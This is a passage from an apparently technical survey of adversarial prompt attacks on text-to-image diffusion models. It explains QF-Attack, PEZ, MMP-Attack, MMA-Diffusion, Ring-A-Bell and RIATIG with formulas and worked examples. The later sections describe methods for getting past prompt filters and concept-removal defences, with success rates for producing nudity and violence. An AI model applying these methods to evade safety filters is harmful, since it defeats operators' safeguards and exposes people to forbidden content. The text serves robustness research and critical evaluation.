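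Yang and colleagues describe the prompts that would all produce a cat as a region in embedding space, with the filter's boundary cutting through it. An adversarial prompt has to lie inside the region and on the permitted side of the boundary. A surrogate for the generator's encoder helps the attacker find the region, but to locate the boundary the attacker needs either a second surrogate, for the filter, or feedback from the target. The reasoning about rotations and errors then applies separately to the filter's surrogate, but with less support, because filters vary far more in design than CLIP encoders do.

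Results on complete systems confirm that these are separate requirements. Li and colleagues ran one set of prompts through the same text classifier in front of three different generators. The classifier let through 75.33 percent of the prompts in every case, because its decisions don't depend on the generator. By one of their two measures, with one picture per prompt, the intended content appeared for 42.67 percent of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 25.33 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 18.67 percent on Stable Diffusion XL.

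The two requirements, passing the filter and getting the right picture, can also conflict. Changes that make a prompt look innocent often make it less likely to produce the intended subject, so the chance of meeting both requirements is not simply the product of the two separate chances. An image filter makes the conflict worse, because a prompt that transfers perfectly produces an unmistakable cat, which is the easiest kind of picture for the filter to block.

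## Changing an image with access only to the text encoder in QF-Attack

An attacker who can shift a prompt's embedding may be able to change the picture without running the generator. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) tested this idea in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack Against Stable Diffusion* by adding five characters to the end of a prompt. Their method, QF-Attack, has an untargeted version, meant to make the picture depart from its prompt in any way, and a targeted version, meant to remove one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

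### The problem the attacker solves

The attacker has a copy of the CLIP text encoder, $\tau$, and a source prompt $x$, such as "a cat asleep beside a clock tower". The untargeted attack looks for the five-character ending $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\tau(x),\ \tau(x \oplus \delta)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ joins the ending to the prompt. The lower the cosine, the further the ending has turned the embedding away from the original. The survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, prints this formula correctly but describes the goal in words as minimising the difference between the embeddings, which is the wrong way round.

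The formula doesn't involve an image, so the attacker can score an ending by running the text encoder once. Generating an image would take tens of passes through the much larger denoising network. Other early attacks did need images. The attack in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates an image during the search, tests whether CLIP still recognises its subject, and computes gradients back through the generator, so the attacker must have the weights of the whole system.

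Inside the encoder, the five characters leave the vectors for "cat" and "clock tower" unchanged. They alter only the vectors at their own positions, at the closing marker, and at the padding that fills the sequence up to 77 positions. In a prompt of ten tokens, the 11 vectors for the opening marker and the prompt stay fixed, and the other 66 can change. In a prompt of 60 tokens, only 16 can change. The generator still receives an intact vector for "cat" along with the altered ones, and the result depends on how much weight cross-attention gives to each. Long prompts should be harder to disturb because fewer vectors can change.

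### Three ways to search over characters

A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, which make about 7.7 billion five-character endings, too many to try. Characters are also discrete, so the attacker can't change one gradually into another. Zhuang and colleagues compared three search methods that handle these problems differently.

The greedy search adds one character at a time, trying each candidate and keeping the one that lowers the cosine most. With 95 candidates, adding five characters takes 475 evaluations. A character that has little effect alone may have a large effect next to another, especially since CLIP's tokenizer can merge neighbouring characters into a single token, but a greedy search discards such a character before trying the pair.

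A genetic search scores a population of endings, keeps those with the lowest cosines, and produces new ones by combining parts of the survivors and changing some characters at random. After many rounds, most of the endings are strong. Since the search can change several characters at once, it can find combinations that the greedy method misses. Neither method uses gradients, so an attacker who could get embeddings from an encoder could run both without access to its weights.

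Projected gradient descent does use the weights. Zhuang and colleagues follow an implementation that Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, designed for fooling text classifiers. It replaces the choice of a token at each position with a list of probabilities $u$, which can change smoothly. At each step the method draws actual tokens according to these probabilities, runs the encoder on the resulting text, and estimates the gradient $g$ of the objective. Then it updates

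$$u \leftarrow \Pi(u - \eta g),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest valid list of probabilities. Suppose a position has three candidates with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and $\eta$ is 0.5. The step gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.15), which adds up to only 0.85, so the projection adds 0.05 to each and returns (0.35, 0.45, 0.20). The second candidate is now the favourite. Hou and colleagues average the gradient over 20 random draws per step because a single draw gives a noisy estimate.

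In the tests on Stable Diffusion, the genetic search lowered the match between prompt and picture the most. Later work weakly supports this ranking. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, compared a gradient search that replaces one token per step with one that replaces several. Replacing several tokens succeeded in 26.4 percent of 1,000 attacks, and replacing one succeeded in 24.4 percent. They consider this consistent with the success of QF-Attack's genetic search, and suggest that CLIP treats a prompt rather like an unordered bag of words, so a search loses little by changing many at once. But a gap of 20 attacks in 1,000 could easily be chance.

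### Finding the coordinates that carry an object

The untargeted objective is poorly suited to removing the dog from "a cat and a dog" because it rewards any change in the embedding, including one that loses the cat and keeps the dog. The targeted attack therefore measures the cosine only on what Zhuang and colleagues call steerable key dimensions, the embedding coordinates that respond consistently to the object being removed.

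To find them, the attacker writes $n$ pairs of sentences, with help from a language model. Both sentences in a pair describe the same scene, but only one includes the object, as in "a clock tower and a dog" and "a clock tower". For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the embedding with the object minus the embedding without it. Each pair then casts a vote on each coordinate $j$, which is +1 if the object raised that coordinate and −1 if it lowered it. The attacker keeps the coordinates on which the votes nearly all agree:

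$$I_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sign}(d_{i,j})\right| > \epsilon n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\epsilon$ a threshold between 0 and 1. The list $I$ of ones and zeros acts as a mask. Writing $\odot$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the targeted attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\tau(x)\odot I,\ \tau(x \oplus \delta)\odot I\big).$$

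Suppose that embeddings have only four coordinates and that adding "and a dog" to four scenes changes them as follows.

| Scene | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock tower | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Bench | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Boat | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Market | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sum of votes | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

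With $\epsilon = 0.9$, a coordinate needs a total above 3.6 or below −3.6, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). Coordinate 2 shows why the attacker counts signs instead of averaging. Its average change of 0.2 is larger in size than coordinate 3's −0.15, but comes almost entirely from the market scene.

Now let the prompt "a cat and a dog" have the embedding (3, 4, −4, 3), and let the search consider three endings.

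| Ending | New embedding | Cosine on all coordinates | Cosine on coordinates 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4, −4, −3) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (4, 4, 3, 3) | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | (4, −4, 3, −3) | −0.5 | 0 |

The untargeted attack selects C, which changes the embedding most. It also ranks A above B, although A leaves both of the dog's coordinates unchanged. The targeted attack rejects A but scores B and C equally, even though only B preserves coordinates 2 and 4, which presumably encode the cat. The masked objective does not reward preserving the cat, so an attacker who wanted to be sure of keeping it would have to add a penalty for changes outside the mask. Zhuang and colleagues report that their targeted attack left the other content of the pictures largely unchanged, so the endings they found must often have resembled B. The formula does not guarantee this, and it may not hold for other searches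 or encoders.

The mask is also specific to one encoder. The coordinates of another CLIP model may be rotated, so the same signs need not agree there, and the attacker would have to repeat the vote for each new surrogate.

### What happened to the pictures

Zhuang and colleagues tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating ten images for each of 20 prompts. They measured the results by CLIP score, which a successful attack should lower.

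| Attack | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Untargeted: no attack | 0.277 |
| Untargeted: random characters | 0.271 |
| Untargeted: genetic search | 0.203 |
| Targeted: no attack | 0.229 |
| Targeted: after the attack | 0.186 |

Random characters lowered the score by 0.006 and the genetic search lowered it by 0.074, about twelve times as much, so nearly all of the effect comes from the search rather than from having stray characters at the end of the prompt. For comparison, Yang and colleagues, in their study of multi-modal vulnerability, scored ordinary pictures of one object against a caption naming another, such as a car against "a photo of a dog", and the average was 0.200. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but a score of 0.203 is about what one would expect from a picture that no longer shows its subject.

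The targeted result is harder to interpret. A drop of 0.043 could mean that the image lost only the dog, or that it lost both the dog and the cat. Telling these apart requires separate scores for the targeted object and the rest of the image, or a person to inspect the images.

CLIP is also imperfect at grading whether a picture matches a caption. Shahgir and colleagues asked three people whether each of 200 generated pictures matched an original caption, a caption with a different object, or neither. CLIP agreed with the majority 62 percent of the time, while InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, agreed 79 percent of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoided grading an attack with the model that built it by using a different CLIP model for each step. Zhuang and colleagues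 do not report doing this, but it probably matters little for QF-Attack. If the grader compares the picture with the clean source prompt, the adversarial characters are not part of the comparison, and the attack chose them without using the image encoder.

The small number of prompts is a more serious problem. Generating ten pictures per prompt evens out the random starting noise, but there are still only 20 independent prompts. Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) reran the untargeted searches on the same generator in *CAHS-Attack*, using 1,000 short prompts ("A photo of" followed by an object) and a set of longer, more detailed ones, and generated 50,000 pictures per evaluation.

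| Prompts | Search | Cosine between the two prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 1.000 | 0.279 |
| Short | Greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 |
| Short | Projected gradient descent | 0.653 | 0.263 |
| Short | Genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 |
| Long | None | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Long | Greedy | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| Long | Projected gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| Long | Genetic | 0.797 | 0.318 |

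The genetic search was again the strongest on short prompts, but its effect was less than a third of the original one, 0.022 against 0.074. On long prompts it had no effect on the CLIP score. The pictures were slightly closer to real photographs than those made without an attack, with an FID of 16.6 against 17.9. Xia and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have given the older searches less time, so their figures could understate what QF-Attack can do. But they tested many more prompts than the original 20, so their figures are a better guide to its typical effect.

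The resistance of long prompts fits the way the encoder works, since a long prompt leaves fewer vectors for the ending to change. It also fits Du and colleagues' finding that random changes to a prompt succeeded, by their own measure, in 79.2 percent of cases with short prompts but only 41.4 percent with long ones. An attack that works only on short prompts may therefore succeed largely because those prompts are easy to disrupt.

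### The WALL-E check

It is easy to explain the effect of stray characters after the fact, but the explanation can be wrong. Zhuang and colleagues tested the obvious explanation for one altered prompt, that the encoder had responded to an apparent play on WALL-E, the robot in the 2008 Pixar film, and found that it did not hold.

The failure is not very surprising, because CLIP may split such a string into tokens unrelated to the name a reader sees in it. A resemblance noticed in a five-character ending is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it by changing the letters or using the name itself. One failed explanation does not show what did change the picture, and a single case is not enough to conclude that wordplay never matters.

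### How much of the weakness lies in the encoder

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability of text-to-image models comes from their text encoders. Their results do show that an attacker can do damage with access to the encoder alone. If adding five characters had barely changed the embedding, the generator would have received nearly the same input and drawn nearly the same picture. The same reasoning supports hardening the encoder as a defence.

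The rest of the generator can also lose an object that the text encoder has represented properly. In one experiment, Du and colleagues encoded a short prompt about a mountain and another about a peafowl separately, so that neither could affect the other's vectors, and then passed both sets of vectors to the generator together. The picture showed almost nothing of the mountain. They attribute this to objects taking shape at different speeds during denoising, with the faster one determining the outline.

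The generator can also produce an image that matches the prompt despite changes in the embedding. In the rerun by Xia and colleagues, the genetic search lowered the cosine for long prompts to 0.797 without lowering the CLIP score. On short prompts, Du and colleagues' method reached a lower cosine than the genetic search (0.522 against 0.600), but its images matched their prompts better (0.269 against 0.257). The distance an ending moves the embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the image. The direction must matter as well, and QF-Attack's untargeted objective does not account for it.

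A better search can produce a stronger attack with the same access. Xia and colleagues' own attack also relies on the CLIP encoder, but it can change more of the prompt than its ending. It lowered the score to 0.149 on short prompts and 0.253 on long ones. QF-Attack's weak results in their tests therefore reflect its restrictions at least as much as any robustness of Stable Diffusion.

### The limits of the experiment

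Zhuang and colleagues optimised their endings on the victim's own text encoder, so the attack did not have to transfer between encoders. Its success is therefore not evidence that the same endings would work on DALL-E 2.

The experiment also did not involve a safety filter. The source prompts were harmless and the attacker only wanted the wrong picture, so nothing blocked the five conspicuous characters. Gao and colleagues object that such strings rarely occur in real use, and they study ordinary mistakes instead, such as "rde" for "red". Those mistakes are better for judging how a generator will perform for honest users, while endings found by searching for maximum damage are better for judging the worst case.

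Finally, QF-Attack can erase content but has no way to add a chosen object. Both of its objectives push an embedding away from its starting point without setting a target. A dog may be replaced by an empty lawn, a bench or a second cat. To obtain a particular new object, the attacker has to give the search a target, as later gradient methods do. When Yang and colleagues adapted QF-Attack's genetic search in this way, an object detector found the new object but not the old one in 14.2 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5.5 percent from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

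## Gradient search over tokens in MMA-Diffusion and MMP-Attack

To change the generated image from a cat to a dog, a suffix must move the prompt's embedding towards a specific point, and very few suffixes do. Just four tokens from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 can form about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ combinations. MMP-Attack and MMA-Diffusion narrow the search using gradients from the text encoder alone.

### Making a discrete prompt continuous

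A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. An attacker can move the stored vector for "cat" one percent of the way toward the vector for "dog" and compute how the encoder's output would change, but the moved vector doesn't correspond to any token, so someone who can only type text can't enter it.

One solution is to search over probabilities of words, as the gradient version of QF-Attack does and as Du and colleagues do in their attack on the whole generator. Another is to optimise the vectors themselves and round them to real tokens. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that rounding only at the end badly damages the result. Rounding after every step can leave the search stuck on the same word indefinitely, because it undoes any step that leaves the vector still closest to the token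 it started from.

Their method, PEZ, keeps the unrounded vectors $P$ throughout and uses the rounded ones only to measure the gradient. With $L$ for the quantity to minimise and $\gamma$ for the step size, each step is

$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad g = \nabla_{P'} L(P'), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma g,$$

where Proj replaces each vector with the nearest one in the encoder's lookup table. Small steps now accumulate in $P$ until they carry it closer to a different token. The idea comes from research on neural networks with binary weights, where repeated rounding had caused the same trouble.

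Wen and colleagues built PEZ for a harmless purpose, finding a short prompt that reproduces a given picture. They maximised the cosine between the prompt's CLIP text embedding and the picture's CLIP image embedding, then gave the prompt to Stable Diffusion 2. For one picture, the resulting prompt contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main elements, along with some gibberish. Across four collections of pictures, the new images had an average similarity to the originals of 0.60 to 0.71, as measured by a larger CLIP model not used in the search. Unrounded vectors reached only 0.41 to 0.55, even though the generator used the same encoder they were tuned on. Presumably these vectors moved to places where there are no tokens and where the encoder's output is of little use to the generator. Longer prompts had a milder form of the same problem. Beyond about 16 tokens, extra length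 kept improving the match in CLIP but did not improve the pictures.

PEZ uses gradients, so it helps against a closed model only if the attacker has a surrogate to take them from. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) presents PEZ as an answer to closed models that give no access to gradients, which is true only under that condition.

### Why MMP-Attack uses a reference picture

In MMP-Attack, Yang, Bai and colleagues add four tokens to a prompt such as "a photo of car" so that the generator draws a different subject, such as a bird, and no car. They concluded that the search needs more than the text embedding of "a photo of bird" as its target, because in their study of 400 prompts covering four subjects, text embeddings mixed the subjects together while image embeddings clustered by subject.

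The 100 sentence templates came from ChatGPT, and the researchers plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a technique that maps long vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. They also reported distances for 12 of the prompts. Sentences from the same template but with different animals were at most 1.8 apart in the text space, while sentences from different templates were 7.3 to 21.4 apart. Distances between images of the same subject were at most 10.9, and distances between images of different subjects were at least 11.8.

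These distances cover about the same range as the coordinates of the t-SNE plot, and the paper does not state whether the researchers measured them there or on the original vectors. If they used the plot, the exact distances mean little, because t-SNE distorts long distances. The ordering is still clear. The generator drew the right animals from the same text encoder's output, which suggests that the encoder keeps the subject but that the subject affects the overall distance less than the rest of the sentence does.

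This makes a text target a weak guide for an attack. "A photo of car" and "a photo of bird" share a template, so their embeddings start out close together, and a search can score well without doing much to remove the car. A photograph of a bird has no such template, so Yang and colleagues add the embedding of a reference picture as a second target. This takes little extra work because CLIP's image encoder is also public.

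### The objective and one step of the search

Let $s_o$ be the original prompt, $Z$ the four vectors that the search adjusts, and $v$ the text embedding of the whole prompt. MMP-Attack solves

$$\max_Z\ \cos(v, v^{\text{image}}) + \lambda \cos(v, v^{\text{text}}), \qquad v = F^t\big(E_\psi(s_o) \oplus \text{Proj}(Z)\big),$$

where $v^{\text{image}}$ is the image embedding of the reference picture, $v^{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding of "a photo of" followed by the target, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the text target, normally 0.1. The objective contains no term that pushes the embedding away from the original object. The car disappears only if moving towards the bird is enough to displace it.

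To pass gradients through the rounding, the method writes the projection of each vector $z$ as

$$\text{Proj}(z) = z + \text{sg}(\psi_j - z),$$

with $\psi_j$ the nearest permitted token's vector. The function sg, short for stop-gradient, returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant when the computer takes derivatives. The two $z$'s cancel in the value, so the encoder receives exactly $\psi_j$. In the derivative only the first $z$ counts, so the gradient passes through as if no rounding had happened. Strictly speaking this gradient is wrong, because a tiny change in $z$ usually leaves the nearest token the same and so has no effect at all. It is a useful fiction as long as $z$ stays near the token it rounds to.

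In a small example of one update, the original prompt is "a photo of a clock tower" and the target is a cat. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, the suffix is one token long, and the encoder adds the token's vector to a fixed vector (3, 3) for the prompt. The image target has direction (0, 1) and the text target has direction (0.6, 0.8). Only two tokens are available, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 1), and earlier steps have brought $z$ to (1, 0.4).

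1. The nearest token is A, at a distance of 0.40 against 0.63 for B. The encoder therefore computes $v$ = (3, 3) + (1, 0) = (4, 3).
2. The cosine of $v$ with the image target is 0.6 and with the text target 0.96, so the objective is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.696.
3. The gradient of the objective at A is (−0.099, 0.132). The image target contributes (−0.096, 0.128), nearly all of it.
4. With a step size of 1, $z$ moves to (0.901, 0.532).
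5. B is now the nearest token, at 0.48 against 0.54. With B in the prompt, $v$ becomes (3.8, 4) and the objective rises to 0.824.

If the search had overwritten $z$ with A before taking the step, it would have moved from (1, 0) to (0.901, 0.132), rounded back to A, and repeated this forever.

The real search runs for 10,000 such steps and keeps the best suffix it finds, which takes about six minutes on one graphics card. Yang and colleagues restricted the vocabulary in two ways. They allowed only tokens that end a word, so that fragments would not join into nonexistent words, and they removed the 20 tokens whose stored vectors were closest to the target's, including its own name. For "dog", that excluded "puppy", "pooch" and "pet", but also "car" and "dad".

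The starting point affects the success rate, as the approximate gradient would suggest. The attack succeeded in 81.8 percent of pictures when it started from four copies of the closest permitted word, and in 74.4 percent when it started from four random words. Starting from the vector of CLIP's end-of-text marker was worst, at 72.3 percent. That marker is not in the permitted vocabulary, so the first rounding jumps to a distant word, and the gradient measured there is a poor guide to where $z$ should move.

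### Results on the models it was tuned on

Yang and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five kinds of object (car, dog, person, bird and knife), with one as the original and the other as the target. They found one suffix per pair and generated 100 pictures with it. A picture counted as a success only if an object detector detected the target and did not detect the original. This is a better test than a CLIP score because the search did not use the detector.

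| Model | Suffix | Original missing | Target present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| | Random words | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| | Genetic search | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| | MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | None | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| | Random words | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| | Genetic search | 18.7% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
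| | MMP-Attack | 95.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% |

In each row the attacker knew the generator's text encoder, so the table does not measure transfer between encoders. Suffixes tuned on one of the two models also worked on the other, though less often.

The genetic search comes from QF-Attack, with its objective changed to approach the text embedding of "a photo of" the target. Yang and colleagues gave it 32 characters and 10,000 evaluations of the encoder, to match MMP-Attack's 10,000 steps. *Cheating Suffix* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), another version of the same paper, also reports results for QF-Attack's original length of five characters, which succeeded in 13.0 percent of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.1 percent on 2.1.

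MMP-Attack uses gradients, a reference picture and whole words, and the genetic search uses none of these, so the table still does not show how much of the 67.6-point lead on Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from the gradient. Giving the genetic search the same reference picture would have made the test fairer.

Yang and colleagues varied the weight of the text target from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$. The attack worked nearly as well with the reference picture alone ($\lambda = 0$) as with a small amount of text added. Success peaked at $\lambda = 0.1$ and fell rapidly beyond it. They conclude that the image target matters more and that the two targets partly conflict.

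The two cosines have different ranges, so the peak at 0.1 does not mean that the text target is worth a tenth of the image target. The cosine between two texts can vary widely. For example, QF-Attack's endings lowered it from 1 to 0.6 on short prompts. The cosine between a text and a picture moves in a narrow band, and MMP-Attack succeeded while raising the average CLIP score only from 0.200 to 0.265. With equal weights, the text target would dominate the search. The researchers did not test the text target alone, which would have shown directly what the picture adds. They also seem to have chosen $\lambda$ on the same 20 pairs they report for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the same setting did even better on 2.1, so this probably did not inflate the result much.

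The short prompts are a more important limitation. Each was "a photo of" plus one noun, and QF-Attack's endings worked far worse on long prompts than on short ones. A user's description of a car, the street it stands in and the light at dusk would probably be harder for four added tokens to override than a four-word prompt.

The suffixes depend little on the original object. When Yang and colleagues attached each suffix tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to prompts for the three other original objects, it succeeded in 34.0 to 99.0 percent of pictures, depending on the pair. The average over all 20 suffixes was 68.5 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for the prompts they were made for. Most of a suffix's effect must therefore come from what its own words evoke.

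### Do the suffixes cheat?

Many of the suffixes more or less name their target. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a "cheating suffix". Of the 40 they published, 20 for each model, 37 contain at least one word clearly linked to the target, such as "terrier" or "chihuahua" for a dog, "buick" or "oldsmobile" for a car, "finch" for a bird, and first names or occupations for a person. The vocabulary filter let these words through because it removed only 20 tokens per target.

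This weakens the attack as evidence of a strange flaw in the generator, because a person who read "a photo of knife tongue pied chihuahua terrier" would also expect a dog. The only clear error in the image is the missing knife.

Yang and colleagues reply that appending the target object to the original prompt does not work. That is plausible, because success requires the original object to disappear, and nothing in "a photo of car bird" would make the generator drop the car. But they report no success rate for this method, and a single noun is too weak a comparison. A better comparison for the four optimised words would be four related words chosen by hand, such as four breeds of dog. Their own search starts from four copies of the closest permitted word, and they could easily have measured the success rate of that starting suffix. Without it, one can't tell how much the 10,000 steps improve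 on simply choosing related words. The control with random words does not help, because it shows only that related words work better than unrelated ones, which nobody doubts.

The suffix "rwby migration reed mone" turned a car into a bird, and it is the best evidence that the search does more than collect synonyms. Each of the four words on its own left the car in the picture, and only the combination produced birds. Yang and colleagues describe all four words as unrelated to birds, but "migration" is related to them, and "reed" occurs in the names of several species. Still, the example shows that weak associations can add up to a strong one. The researchers do not report the same word-by-word test for the other 39 suffixes.

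How much the criticism matters depends on the attack's purpose. If an operator banned the word "dog" and its 19 nearest neighbours, an attacker could use "chihuahua" to get past the ban, and calling that cheating would not protect the operator. But the researchers tested the suffixes only against the list that the search had already avoided, so the suffixes were certain to pass. A longer list, or a filter that compares the meaning of the whole prompt with "dog", would have a good chance of stopping most of them.

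### Two attacks aimed at safety measures

MMP-Attack studies robustness, which Yang, Bai and colleagues explicitly distinguish from safety, where the attacker wants an image the operator forbids. They consider their task harder because the original prompt stays in place and competes with the suffix. In a safety attack, the attacker can usually write the entire prompt but must also get past a filter.

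MMA-Diffusion is an attack of the second kind. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MMA-Diffusion*, start from a target prompt that the filter would refuse and look for another prompt with nearly the same text embedding but none of the listed words:

$$\max_{p}\ \cos\big(\tau(p_{\text{target}}),\ \tau(p)\big).$$

MMA-Diffusion also uses the encoder's gradients, but to choose replacement tokens rather than to move vectors. To take a harmless example, the attacker would want the complete scene of "a cat asleep beside a clock tower" without using the word "cat", whereas MMP-Attack only aims for a picture that contains a cat and not the original subject. A text target therefore suits MMA-Diffusion better than MMP-Attack, because the attacker also wants to preserve the rest of the sentence.

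On Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose encoder the attackers knew, 83.37 percent of MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced forbidden content in at least one of four pictures, averaged over three automatic detectors. With one picture per prompt, the figure was 67.54 percent. MMP-Attack's 81.8 percent also counts single pictures, so it should be compared with the second figure, but the tasks differ too much to rank the attacks. The detectors checked for any forbidden content, so the score does not show that a picture matched its target prompt in detail.

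For comparison, Yang, Gao and colleagues adapted three versions of QF-Attack to the same objective and report averages of 21 to 29 percent for them, but the individual detectors' figures in the same table average 25 to 37 percent. MMA-Diffusion remains far ahead after this correction, partly because it avoids the listed words. The adapted versions had no effective way to do this, so the filter rejected many of their prompts. Human-written prompts reached 61 percent without any optimisation, although they only had to produce some forbidden content, not a particular scene.

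*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) attacks generators that developers have altered to stop them drawing a certain concept, such as cats. Instead of filtering prompts or pictures, these developers retrain the generator or steer it away from the concept during denoising. Ring-A-Bell searches for a prompt whose text embedding matches that of an ordinary prompt with the removed concept added. The search needs only a public text encoder, and the attack succeeds if the generator produces any picture that contains the concept.

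The tests used 95 prompts for nudity removal and 250 for violence removal. Against Erased Stable Diffusion, a retrained model, the share of prompts that produced nudity rose from 12.63 percent for the unaltered prompts to 35.79 percent for the adversarial ones. Against the strictest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generator without retraining it, the share rose from 2.11 to 42.11 percent. The gains for violence were much smaller, from 42.4 to 54 percent on Erased Stable Diffusion and from 16 to 19.2 percent on Safe Latent Diffusion. The high starting figure for violence on the retrained model suggests that the removal had not worked well, so the attack had less to restore.

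Ring-A-Bell normally uses a genetic search, but Hsu and colleagues also ran PEZ on the same objective, a comparison missing from the MMP-Attack study. Across eight generators and the two concepts, the genetic search did better in 12 of 16 cases, PEZ did better in 3, and they tied in 1. This genetic search was allowed far more evaluations than the one MMP-Attack beat. CAHS-Attack, by Xia and colleagues, also avoids the encoder's gradients. It uses a tree search guided by CLIP, and it lowered CLIP scores more than QF-Attack's gradient version. Gradients reduce the number of evaluations needed, but a longer search without them can do as well or better, and much of MMP-Attack's advantage over the genetic baseline probably comes from the reference picture.

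## Genetic search for natural-looking prompts in RIATIG

*RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses a genetic search, but it scores each candidate prompt by the picture the generator produces from it, not by the prompt's text embedding. It looks for prompts that produce a chosen picture and read like ordinary English but do not describe that picture. The attacker supplies a target picture, a plain description of it, and a starting sentence about something else. In the demonstration published with the code, the starting sentence is about cows grazing, and the target is a red and white boat on a lake.

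### The objective

Let $G$ be the generator, $y_t$ the target picture and $x_t$ its plain description. RIATIG looks for the prompt $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\ S\big(G(x), y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x_t) > \eta .$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's image embeddings of the two pictures, and $D$ is one minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's text embeddings of the two prompts. If $\eta$ is 0.3, a prompt with a text cosine of 0.9 to the description is too close, however high its $S$, but one with a text cosine of 0.6 is acceptable, and the search ranks it by $S$ alone.

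RIATIG limits how similar a prompt can be to the target image's description. This only simulates a filter that blocks prompts too close to a forbidden description, because the targets were harmless scenes that there was no reason to block. The attacker supplies the target image, so the search can compare it directly with a generated image, even on a system that would block the plain description.

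### How the search runs

The search begins with 300 altered copies of the starting sentence and then repeats these steps:

1. The generator draws a picture for every candidate, and CLIP scores each picture against the target.
2. The search keeps the 25 best candidates and draws pairs of parents from them, favouring higher scores.
3. It combines each pair into a new sentence, a step called crossover, until it has 50 new sentences.
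4. It alters some of the new sentences at random, which is the mutation step.
5. It saves every sentence whose picture is similar enough to the target and whose text is far enough from the description.

Liu and colleagues explain the method with an example in which the description "a clock that is on the side of a tower" becomes the finished prompt "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r". Crossover could produce this by combining one parent that has "cassavas" in place of "clock" with another that has a space inside "tower". The generator still draws the clock, perhaps because when a caption describes something on the side of a tower, it is usually a clock. If so, "cassavas" matters less than the seven ordinary words that follow it.

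Mutation can introduce a small spelling error or a look-alike character, or replace a whole word with a related one. To find replacements, the search uses Word2vec, a model that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. The search takes neighbours of the words in the *target's* description, leaves out the closest, and keeps those that have the right part of speech and that a language model scores as fluent in context.

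To decide which word to change, an attacker with white-box access computes how strongly the picture's score depends on each word's vector. Under black-box access, the attacker deletes one word at a time, has the generator draw the shortened sentence, and notes how far the score falls. Suppose the full sentence about the clock scores 0.80. Without "tower" it scores 0.55, without "clock" 0.60, and without any of the other eight words 0.79. The importance values are then 0.25, 0.20 and 0.01, and the method turns them into probabilities with

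$$I_n = \frac{e^{|g_n|}}{\sum_i e^{|g_i|}},$$

where $g_n$ is the change in score for word $n$. This gives "tower" a 12.1 percent chance of selection, "clock" 11.5 percent, and each of the other words 9.5 percent. Picking blindly would give every word 10 percent, so the formula hardly favours the important words unless the program enlarges the scores first. The same holds for the choice of parents, where a lead of 0.3 in similarity makes a candidate only 1.35 times as likely to be drawn. Most of the selection pressure must come from discarding all but the best 25. The published code has a switch that turns word importance off, which also saves the ten extra pictures that a ten-word sentence requires.

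The mutation rate $p$ adapts to the search's progress. If $s_c$ is the best score in round $c$, the rule is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|s_c - s_{c-1}|}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.01$ and the paper's starting rate of 0.8, a rise in the best score from 0.60 to 0.70 gives a new rate of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the score then rises only to 0.72, the rate becomes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. While scores are improving quickly, a low rate protects combinations of words that work. When scores stall, the surviving sentences have usually become similar, so crossover produces little that is new and the search needs new words. The rule is crude because a sharp fall in the best score lowers the rate just as a sharp rise does, and an unchanged score causes division by zero unless the program sets a cap.

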